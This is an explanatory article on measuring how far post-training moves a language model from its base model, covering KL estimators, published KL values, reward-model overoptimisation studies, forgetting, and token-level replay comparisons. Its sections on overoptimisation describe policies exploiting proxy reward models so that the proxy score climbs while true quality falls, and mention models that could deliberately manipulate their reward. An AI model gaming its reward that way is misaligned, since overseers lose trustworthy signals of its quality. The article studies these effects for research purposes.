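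Sources disagree somewhat about how demanding the exact sums are to compute. Amini and colleagues note that a model has to compute scores for the whole vocabulary anyway to generate a token, so the running time stays of the same order. *kl estimators* (2026), a post on a personal blog, argues that those scores already take up much of a graphics card's memory and that a full-vocabulary KL calculation needs more than what remains. Memory is a bigger concern for training, where the calculation has to fit alongside everything else, than for measuring a finished model.

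Better estimates also seem to improve training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the k1 version of the penalty's gradient and 18 with their own version, varying the strength of the penalty. Their version produced 76% of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, and 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats.

### What the published values measure

According to the blog post *kl estimators*, papers almost never report which estimator they used, and replacing k1 with k3 in the same training recipe changes the final reward by single-digit percentage points. One blog post is weak evidence about the whole literature, but the GPT-2 results show how much the choice of estimator can matter. Studies also differ in their prompts, maximum response length and reference model. Published values are therefore not directly comparable, even when all are in nats.

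The best-known early values come from RLHF. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each starting model was "context-distilled", meaning it had been trained to reproduce, without a prompt, the predictions of a 52-billion-parameter model that was prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers. They report that the KL from this starting point was typically below 100 nats. They capped responses at 128 tokens in most experiments, so a KL of 100 nats would mean an average of at least 0.78 nats per token.

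Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, started from GPT-3 models that had already undergone SFT on InstructGPT's example responses. They applied both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and calculated the KL for best-of-n with the formula given earlier. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same formula for the much newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They sampled up to 8,192 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL of up to 8.0 nats.

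| Run | Policy size | Reference model | Measured over | Estimator | KL, nats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness | 13M to 52B | context-distilled model | response | average over policy samples | typically below 100 | Bai and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning on a proxy reward | 1.2B and 6B | GPT-3 after SFT | response | | | Gao and colleagues |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1.2B | GPT-3 after SFT | response | formula | about 6 | Gao and colleagues |
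| Best-of-60,000 | 1.2B | GPT-3 after SFT | response | formula | about 10 | Gao and colleagues |
| DPO for positive film reviews | | GPT-2 tuned on IMDB | response | k1 and exact sums | 6.76 | Amini and colleagues |
| Best-of-8,192 | 4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | response | formula | 8.0 | Aouad and colleagues |

Gao and colleagues plot the KL of their reinforcement learning runs but don't state values in the text, so that cell is empty. The best-of-n formula gives an upper limit on the KL, which is close to the actual value for long responses.

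None of the reference models in the table is strictly a base model, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been fully post-trained. None of the runs trained a reasoning model or a tool-using agent. These write much longer outputs, so a KL value for a 128-token chat response is a poor guide to their distance from the base model.

### Why reward grows with the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found that reward rose almost linearly with the square root of KL during much of RLHF training, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times as much KL. The slope was roughly the same for models of different sizes.

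Their explanation treats training as a small change δ to the starting policy π₀. Expanding the KL in powers of δ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0+\delta\,\|\,\pi_0)\approx\sum_y\delta(y)+\sum_y\frac{\delta(y)^2}{2\,\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is zero because probability added to some responses has to come from others, so the leading term of the KL is quadratic in δ. The expected reward changes in proportion to δ. This would fail if the starting policy were already at a peak of the reward, where small changes have no first-order effect, but nobody had optimised it for this reward. The reward therefore grows with the square root of KL.

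If the starting policy gives two possible responses a probability of 0.5 each, moving to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a KL of 0.020 nats. Moving twice as far, to 0.7 and 0.3, doubles the gain in expected reward but roughly quadruples the KL, to 0.082 nats.

Bai and colleagues infer that this small-change approximation holds for most of RLHF training. That is hard to accept for whole responses, since a KL of even 5 nats makes the typical response about 150 times as probable as before. The approximation is more plausible for single tokens. A KL of 5 nats spread over 128 tokens is about 0.04 nats per token, and both the KL and the effects on reward could then add up along the response.

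Aouad and colleagues reach the square root without assuming a small change. In their model, the rewards of the possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the starting policy chooses among them without regard to reward. A standard inequality from information theory then limits the average gain Δ of any policy whose KL is at most K. For every positive number t,

$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

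The first term shrinks as t grows and the second increases, so the tightest limit is where they are equal, at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. Substituting this value gives

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

A KL of 2 nats allows a reward gain of at most two standard deviations, and 8 nats at most four. Bai and colleagues had guessed that their straight line might be an upper bound on the reward achievable at a given KL, and this theorem gives a bound of that shape for normally distributed rewards.

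A similar bound on harm would be very useful for safety, but harm is unlikely to follow a normal distribution. The earlier policy that raised the probability of one harmful response from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³ has a KL of only about 0.02 nats, so the formula would limit the rise in average harm to 0.2 standard deviations. The actual rise is 1,000 standard deviations, because the base model's harm is concentrated in one extremely rare response.

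Bai and colleagues also ask whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only concentrates it on a subset of its existing behaviour, a question they call "perhaps ill-defined". They propose that the second might correspond to the region where the line is straight. They base this partly on earlier work on summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues, who drew N responses, kept the best k, and plotted the average reward against log(N/k). The reward followed a similar pattern. This procedure is the practical quantilizer described earlier, with q = k/N, but a similar reward curve doesn't show that a trained policy has a quantilizer's limit on its density ratios.

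### When the true reward falls

The reward in these straight-line plots is the score from a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model. To test how far the score could be trusted, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained policies on one model's score and evaluated them with the other. The two scores agreed closely at first, but in one set of runs they diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the evaluation model giving lower scores. The scores agreed for longer when the preference models were larger.

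At an earlier stage of the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to every remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness.

To measure the problem systematically, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every policy would have been too expensive. They called this model's score the gold reward. They had the model label 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies for the proxy score and checked the gold reward along the way.

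The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of KL, these curves fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. α sets the initial rise, which is close to Bai and colleagues' straight line, and β sets how quickly the gains turn into losses. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at zero, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold for very small distances.

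Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The curve predicted the new results well.

The paper also includes the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score almost four times as high but a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

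Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting on the proxy would still raise the gold reward, though by less than selecting on the gold reward itself. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation pushes the policy towards text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which could be true of its training examples but false for very long answers.

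Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold reward declined more slowly. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL. It made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much like stopping the run sooner, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

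Gao and colleagues found KL to be a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more KL to reach the same proxy score, and it also needed more to reach its peak gold reward. Some of that KL may come from changes unrelated to the reward, such as new phrasing habits. They add that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could substantially change a policy's behaviour with only a small increase in KL.

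The same shape appears when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgement of which response was better in place of the gold reward. That curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL.

Aouad and colleagues ask how the safe amount of KL depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, M comparisons limit the possible gain to

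$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more KL can't increase the maximum gain. The logarithm grows slowly. With p = 0.01, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the useful KL budget from 5.3 to 9.9 nats.

They tested the role of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, the best gold reward fitted a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for a line in M. A line in ln M fitted almost as well as the square root, with an R² of 0.990, and slightly better when the labels contained errors. The experiment therefore supports slow, roughly logarithmic growth more strongly than the square root specifically. It involved no reinforcement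 learning, only selecting or reweighting the 8,192 sampled responses.

All these curves may not hold for more capable models. Gao and colleagues note that none of their policies could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and they advise caution in extrapolating to systems that can.

### Distance across several rounds of training

Developers can reduce overoptimisation by collecting fresh preferences and training a new reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that d, the square root of KL, adds up across rounds and that α and β stay the same. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gold reward is

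$$k\times\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

The extra βd ln k is the gain from updating the reward model. This gain can't grow indefinitely as the rounds get shorter, because the curve is unreliable at very small distances.

Their assumption also illustrates how much the total KL can differ from the sum of the KLs of separate stages. If two stages each have a KL of 4 nats, each covers a distance of d = 2. Under the assumption, these distances add to d = 4, so the total KL is 16 nats, not 8. In the small-change approximation, this happens when both stages push the policy in the same direction. Two unrelated changes would give about 8 nats, and a second stage that undid the first would give zero.

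### KL and forgetting

*RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, compares SFT with reinforcement learning and finds that both can reach similar performance on a new task, but SFT degrades the model's earlier abilities more. The best predictor of this forgetting was the KL between the fine-tuned model and the model before fine-tuning, measured on the new task.

ParityMNIST, a small experiment using images of handwritten digits, made the comparison easier to control. SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning at the same accuracy, but when forgetting was plotted against KL, the results for both methods fell on the same curve. This suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

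KL measured only on prompts from the new task predicts losses on old tasks, which Lambert notes is surprising. Lambert quotes an R² of 0.96, which suggests a very close relationship. Developers could use the measurement to estimate forgetting without testing every earlier ability.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also compares SFT with reinforcement learning, and again reinforcement learning had both smaller KLs and less forgetting. But the relationship between KL and forgetting was weaker. Across all the paper's models, training methods and datasets, the correlation was only 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27), and some models with a larger KL had forgotten less.

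Several differences could explain the gap. *Retaining by Doing* estimated each KL from only 100 examples, and random error in those estimates would weaken the correlation. It also pooled different models and datasets, so KL could track forgetting well within each group even if the relationship differed between groups. *Retaining by Doing* notes that the evidence in *RL's Razor* comes mostly from synthetic tasks.

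If distance matters more than the training method, SFT on data that keeps the model close to its starting point should also cause little forgetting. *RL's Razor* constructed an ideal set of SFT labels to test this prediction. *Retaining by Doing* provides some support from a more practical setting, where SFT on responses generated during reinforcement learning reduced forgetting.

Both studies use KL(initial‖trained), the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty. This is a natural choice for studying lost abilities because it gives most weight to outputs the initial model favoured. The quantilizer argument, however, is about outputs that training made more common. If the initial model almost never gave a harmful response, that response can become much more likely while barely changing this KL.

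## At how many token positions does post-training change the prediction?

Researchers compare the two models' predictions one token at a time to find where they differ, because a KL value for a whole response does not show this. In most of these comparisons, the predictions differ clearly at only a minority of positions, and some researchers conclude from this that post-training changes a model only superficially.

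### Replaying a response through the base model

The post-trained model writes a response to a prompt. The base model then processes the same prompt and response, and at each position it computes probabilities for the next token given all the text before it. One pass through the base model covers every position, so the method takes little compute. A program then compares the two models' predictions.

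The simplest comparison uses the base rank of each token that the post-trained model chose, which is the token's position when the vocabulary is sorted from most to least probable under the base model. In the three-token vocabulary from the France example, the base model gave "What" a probability of 0.50 and "Paris" 0.30, so "Paris" has a base rank of 2. The full stop that follows has a base rank of 1, because its base probability was 0.75.

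A second option is to record the base model's probability for the chosen token. This distinguishes a token that was almost as probable as the base model's top prediction from one that had almost no probability.

Ranks and single probabilities both ignore the rest of the vocabulary. A divergence compares the complete distributions, and studies of this kind use either KL or the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. If P and Q are the two models' next-token distributions and M is their average, then

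$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

For example, if only two tokens were possible and training lowered the probability of one from 0.9 to 0.5, the JS divergence would be about 0.10 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69.

### Chat models in 2023

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) proposed the rank comparison in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They gave 1,000 instructions to Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had post-trained with SFT and RLHF, and generated its responses with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. They then ran those responses through the base model, Llama-2-7b.

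Token positions fall into three groups. A position is unshifted if the chat model's token is also the base model's first choice, marginal if the base model ranks it second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. On average, 77.7% of tokens were at unshifted positions and 92.2% were at unshifted or marginal ones, leaving 7.8% at shifted positions.

Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct, gave similar results. Both post-trained models had gone through SFT without RLHF. Lin and colleagues put the share of shifted positions at 5–7% across all three pairs, although the 7.8% for Llama-2 is slightly above that range.

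Many of the shifted tokens set the tone or structure of a reply, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here". Others belong to refusals and warnings, including "cannot", "sorry" and the first part of "apologise". Factual content mostly fell at unshifted positions. In one example, the answer was "Chihuahua", which the base model also ranked first when given the preceding text.

The differences were largest at the start of a response. The average KL at each position fell as the response went on, and the base model's probability for the chat model's token rose, reaching almost 1 in places. After roughly the first five tokens, the average base rank was below 5.

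Lin and colleagues took these results as direct support for the "superficial alignment" hypothesis, which holds that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it the style of an assistant. The results are reasonable evidence for the claim about knowledge on questions like the one about dogs. However, the "stylistic" category is broad enough to include tokens such as "cannot" at the start of a reply, which determines whether the user gets help at all.

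In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) applied the same test to larger models, including Llama-2-70b and Gemma-2-27b. They found that the base model's uncertainty predicts where the shifts occur. When Llama-2-70b gave its first choice a probability below 0.1 on school maths problems, the chat version had a different first choice more than 90% of the time. The base model's first choice had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of all positions, but at over 80% of the shifted ones.

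Some of this pattern would appear after almost any further training, because rank comparisons are most sensitive where the base model is least certain. When several tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in their probabilities can reorder them, but a token with a probability of 0.95 stays first unless training changes its probability a lot.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

The chat models learned from example responses and human preferences. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba tested whether RLVR has a similar effect. The team compared the next-token distributions of the main base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with those of two versions trained with reinforcement learning.

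Both versions were trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The SimpleRL version uses GRPO with fairly strict limits on how far the model can change. The other uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets each update raise a token's probability further.

The team generated 32 answers to each problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and replayed them through the base model. The JS divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. DAPO was trained without a KL penalty, so such a penalty alone can't explain why the changes are sparse. The team found similar patterns with a Mistral model, with graduate-level science questions, and with a Qwen3 model trained for longer.

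The measurement makes the predictions look more alike than they are, because the team computed the divergences from truncated distributions. It sampled with a "top-p" of 0.7, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 70% of the probability. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.71 and the other gives it 0.99, both truncated distributions contain only that token and the JS divergence is exactly zero, even though the full log-ratio for the token is 0.33 nats. The team again found sparse changes when it repeated the comparison with estimates of the full distributions, so truncation doesn't explain the main result. But a divergence "near zero" can still hide small differences at many positions.

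Even at positions where the JS divergence exceeded 0.1, training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. The reinforcement-learned model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, both models had the same top token, so a rank test would have missed a large change in probability.

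Under DAPO, the trained model's first choice had a base probability below 0.01 at about 5% of these high-divergence positions. If training raised such a token to a probability of 0.9, its density ratio would be at least 90. *Sparse but Critical* suggests that these rare, large promotions may matter for the gains in reasoning. They also matter for a quantilizer-style argument, which depends on the largest ratios, not the typical ones.

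The changed positions don't correspond to a fixed list of words. "The" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions under DAPO, but divergence was low at most of its occurrences. DAPO also changed some of the base model's confident predictions, which differs from the pattern Fei and colleagues found in chat models. SimpleRL's changes were more concentrated at positions where the base model was uncertain.

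A looser limit on updates seems to spread the changes over more positions. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with DAPO under two settings of this limit, the stricter setting changed fewer positions, but its most extreme changes were larger.

### Supervised fine-tuning and long reasoning

SFT changed more positions than reinforcement learning. The Qwen Pilot Team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 reasoning examples from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model had more high-divergence positions than the DAPO model, and its divergence stayed elevated throughout the response. It also more often promoted tokens to which the base model had assigned low probability.

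This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model closer to its starting point. But the training text also differed, because the SFT model imitated another model's reasoning while the DAPO model learned from its own answers. SFT on text closer to the base model's own output might change the prediction at fewer positions.

Other results for reasoning models also differ from the 2023 pattern. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to write responses and replayed them through smaller Qwen models. They counted a position as misaligned if the two models ranked different tokens first. When the smaller model was a base or instruction-tuned model, the misalignment rate fell to about 0.2 early in the response, then rose and stayed at about 0.3. When an ordinary instruction-tuned model was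 compared with a base model, the rate fell and stayed low, as in the 2023 study.

The 0.3 figure is comparable to the 22.3% of tokens that were not Llama-2's first choice, rather than the 7.8% that ranked below third. It comes from comparing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, so it doesn't measure how far the larger model moved from its own base. Size alone is unlikely to explain the rebound, though, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed closely with the larger model from the start.

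The disagreements clustered at the beginnings of sentences, often on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Within a sentence, the disagreement rate fell from about 0.4 to 0.15 over the first several tokens. Each new sentence in a long chain of reasoning is another opportunity for the models to differ, which helps explain why the rate doesn't fall with length as it does in a chat reply.

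Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found another pattern in *Think Outside the Policy*, which tracks token ranks on 500 maths problems. After GRPO, the share of shifted tokens stayed roughly level for the first 60% of the response and then dropped steeply. They interpret the drop as a failure to explore, in which the model returns to the outputs most likely under its starting policy. The end of a maths solution may also be easier to predict, because most of the work is already in the text by then. Their main starting models are Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, not the "Base" releases, so the reference models had probably already been post-trained.

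| Source | Model that wrote the text | Model that replayed it | What counts as a difference | Share of positions | Pattern along the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-2-7b | base rank below first | 22.3% | declines |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-2-7b | base rank below third | 7.8% | declines |
| *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | JS divergence not near zero | under 17% | high at the start, slight rise at the end |
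| *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-32B with SimpleRL | Qwen2.5-32B | JS divergence not near zero | under 2% | high at the start, slight rise at the end |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-1.5B, base or instruct | different first choice | about 20%, then about 30% | falls, then rises |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3 after GRPO | starting model | change in token rank | | level for 60%, then a steep fall |

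The shares in the table depend on the test as much as on the training. Llama-2-7b-chat's share is 7.8% under one test and 22.3% under another, and neither figure can be converted into a share based on JS divergence.

### Swapping tokens between the models

A changed prediction might not affect the answer. To find out how much the changed positions matter, the Qwen Pilot Team generated text with two models at once. In the forward version of the experiment, the base model wrote the response, but its token was replaced with one from the model trained with reinforcement learning wherever the JS divergence between the two models exceeded a threshold. In the reverse version, the models switched roles. The team also limited the number of replacements, after which the main model finished the response alone, to see how accuracy changed with the number of replacements.

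The table gives the number of swaps needed to roughly reach the other model's accuracy. It excludes cases where both models supplied the same token.

| Problems | Training method | Main writer | Tokens changed per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | base | 38 | 3.86% | 8.23% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | reinforcement-learned | 29 | 5% | 25.52% | below 8.3% |
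| AIME 2024 | DAPO | base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.23% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | reinforcement-learned | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | base | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | reinforcement-learned | 31 | 4.73% | 12.71% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | base | 230 | 6.47% | 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | reinforcement-learned | 181 | 9.89% | 32% | below 4.5% |

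Replacing 29 tokens erased SimpleRL's gains on the 2024 problems. The replacements were mostly reasonable words in context, and a reader might notice little difference. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, which suggests that the gains don't depend on a single token. Swapping tokens at random positions raised accuracy much more slowly.

On AIME 2025, both forward mixtures scored higher than the reinforcement-learned models, with more than 14% against SimpleRL's 12.71% and more than 33% against DAPO's 32%. These differences may mean little, because an AIME year has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

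The exact counts depend on the threshold, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 across these experiments. The reinforcement-learned model chose each swapped-in token after processing all the text so far, so the swaps could work like hints from a better solver. The forward results therefore don't show that the base model could easily have found the solutions alone.

*Sparse but Critical* concludes that RLVR steers the model towards lines of reasoning that remain accessible to the base model. This is plausible for individual tokens, because most of the promoted tokens were already likely. But even small increases in probability compound over a whole response. If reinforcement learning made each of the 38 changed tokens only twice as likely, their combined density ratio would be about 270 billion, or 26 nats. For 280 tokens, the same assumption gives 194 nats.

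A separate training experiment gives weaker evidence that the changed positions are special, because two opposite modifications to DAPO helped by almost the same amount. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 45.1% with extra weight on tokens whose predictions were changing quickly, and to 44.9% with extra weight on tokens whose predictions were changing slowly. The benefit may therefore not come from targeting the right tokens.

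### Does a small share mean a small move?

The ranks from 2023 are enough to calculate a minimum distance for a greedy chat model. If a token ranks fourth or lower in the base model's prediction, at least three other tokens are as likely or more likely. The four probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the token's probability is at most 1/4. By the same reasoning, a token that ranks second or third has a probability of at most 1/2.

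Under greedy decoding, the policy gives its chosen token a probability of 1. The log-ratio is therefore at least ln 4, or 1.39 nats, at a shifted position, and at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at a marginal one. At an unshifted position it is at least zero. Log-ratios add up along a response, so a 200-token reply with the average shares for Llama-2-7b-chat has a log-ratio of at least

$$200\times(0.145\times\ln 2+0.078\times\ln 4)\approx 42\ \text{nats}$$

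The greedy policy is then at least 10¹⁸ times as likely as the base model to give this reply, even though both have the same most likely token at more than three-quarters of the positions. The true ratio must be higher, because the calculation assumes that the base model gave probability 1 to the token at every unshifted position and gave the other tokens the highest probabilities their ranks allow.

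Much of this distance comes from greedy decoding, which removes all randomness from the policy. Even without post-training, a greedy version of the base model would be far from the ordinary base model. If the base model's first choice typically had a probability of 0.8, a greedy 200-token reply from it would have a log-ratio of about 45 nats, with every position unshifted.

A near-tie shows how this inflates the figure. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and post-training reverses them. The greedy policy always picks the second token, so the log-ratio is 0.71 nats. With ordinary sampling, the log-ratio for that token is only 0.04 nats.

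Scoring the same reply with the chat model's ordinary probabilities would remove the effect of greedy decoding. The ranks imply that the base model's log-probability for the reply is at most about −42. If the chat model's were −30, the log-ratio would be at least 12 nats, still a factor of more than 100,000. Lin and colleagues don't give the chat model's log-probabilities for whole replies, so we can't tell from the ranks alone how much of the 42 nats would remain.

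However, a developer who deploys a model with greedy decoding can't ignore the 42 nats. A quantilizer's guarantee applies to the distribution the system actually uses, and Carey's point about deterministic strategies also applies to greedy decoding. The choice of decoding method can therefore break the guarantee even if the weights have not changed.

With ordinary sampling, the number of shifted positions does not set a minimum distance. For example, the base model might give four tokens probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, and training might change them to 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.26. The position counts as shifted because the last token moves from fourth place to first, but the KL at that position is only about 0.001 nats. Conversely, if training raises the probability of the base model's first choice from 0.40 to 0.99, the position stays unshifted, but the log-ratio increases by 0.91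 nats whenever the policy picks that token.

Small differences can also accumulate at positions that count as unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* proves a limit for a version of the swapping experiment that uses a KL threshold. If the main model writes only where its KL from the other model is at most ε, the KL of the mixture from the other model over whole responses is at most

$$\varepsilon\times\text{(average number of positions without a swap)}$$

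If 5,000 positions each have a KL below a threshold of 0.01 nats, their total KL can be up to 50 nats. The paper notes that the KL at these positions is usually far below the threshold, so the total may be much smaller. But these small values need to be measured and added up before they can be ignored.

Long responses also turn small percentages into large counts. If 17% of positions change in a 10,000-token response, that is 1,700 positions.

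### A prefix the base model might never have written

At every position, replay gives the base model the post-trained model's text up to that point. An unshifted token therefore shows what the base model predicts after the post-trained model has started the answer, but the base model might have started it differently.

In an example from Lin and colleagues, the untuned model fluently produced the answer once the opening "Thank you for asking! The" was in place. Without such an opening, base models often repeat the question, invent further questions, or add background instead of answering. A comparison that starts after the opening misses this difference.

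The prefix can also influence what kind of text the base model produces. In another experiment, the same researchers gave base models a system prompt and as few as three assistant-style example answers. On their tests, the prompted base models could match or beat some post-trained chat models. The first hundred tokens of a chat reply might have a similar effect during replay. If so, the decline in disagreement along the response could come partly from the base model picking up the style, and not only from post-training having changed later predictions less.

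Replay is still a valid way to calculate KL(policy‖base), which is an average over the policy's own responses. The total log-ratio includes the contribution of an unlikely opening, but reducing the result to a share of positions hides how large that contribution is. An opening token with a base probability of one in a million adds almost 14 nats to a greedy policy's log-ratio, but it counts as only one shifted position out of 200.

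Replay also covers only text that the post-trained model generates. If the base model would have continued a quiz with ten more questions, but the post-trained model stops after one answer, those questions never appear in the text. Replaying the base model's responses through the post-trained model would show what post-training removed, and could give a different share of changed positions.

### A few tokens can redirect the rest

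The first words of a response can determine most of what follows. Fei and colleagues used this to steer large base models with small post-trained ones. Whenever the probability of the base model's most likely next word fell below a threshold, the small model supplied a word and the base model continued from there.

In one example, the base model Llama-2-70b was asked how many of 43 students didn't make a basketball team if 26 were called back. On its own, it answered 21. When the small model supplied "Sure, I'd" at the start and "So, let's" later, the base model worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 17.

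The small model supplied about 10% of the output. Across 11 benchmarks, this raised Llama-2-70b's average score from 33.8% to 57.9%, slightly above the full-sized chat model's 56.7%. Gemma-2-27b's average rose from 12.4% to 70.3%, compared with 74.4% for its post-trained version. A base model that scores only 12.4% is probably failing to answer many questions in a usable form, so part of the gain came from getting it to attempt the task.

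Li and colleagues obtained a similar result with reasoning models. They let a large reasoning model write the first few tokens of a sentence and a smaller model finish it. On four benchmarks, this kept 86–100% of the large model's performance and reduced theoretical computation by 30–50%.

Steering can also change whether a model does something harmful. Suppose the first token of a 500-token response decides whether the model refuses a dangerous request or complies, and the base model complies with probability 0.001. If post-training raises this to 0.999 and leaves every later prediction the same, only 0.2% of the positions have changed, but compliance is 999 times as likely. The KL is about 6.9 nats. A model that learned a new spelling convention could differ from its base at many more positions without becoming any more likely to comply.

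## How likely does the base model find the post-trained model's outputs?

The base model's negative log-probability for a whole response accounts for how unlikely the new tokens were under that model, which the share of changed positions does not. This score is 3.79 nats for the response in the France example. Its average over many of the policy's responses is called the cross-entropy.

Researchers usually divide the score by the number of tokens T and take the exponential, which gives the perplexity:

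$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\right)$$

The perplexity of the three-token France response is about 3.5. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, when the base model predicts every token with certainty. A perplexity of 1.2 corresponds to 0.18 nats per token.

Several studies have found that models trained with reinforcement learning write text that has low perplexity under the base model. This perplexity depends on how varied the trained model's responses are as well as on how far the model has moved from the base. Low perplexity alone therefore can't show that the training added nothing new, as some of these studies conclude.

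### Entropy plus KL

For any response, the base model's negative log-probability equals the policy's own negative log-probability plus the log-ratio. In the France example, 3.79 = 0.84 + 2.95. Averaging over the policy's responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[-\log\pi_0(y)\right]=H(\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average negative log-probability of its responses under the policy itself. It is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses, and zero when it always gives the same one. A policy can therefore get a lower score by giving less varied responses, even while its KL from the base model grows.

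Suppose the base model gives one response a probability of 0.01 and spreads the rest so widely that its entropy is 50 nats. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Entropy, nats | KL from base, nats | Cross-entropy, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| the base model itself | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| a slightly changed policy, equally varied | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| a collapsed policy that always gives the 0.01 response | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

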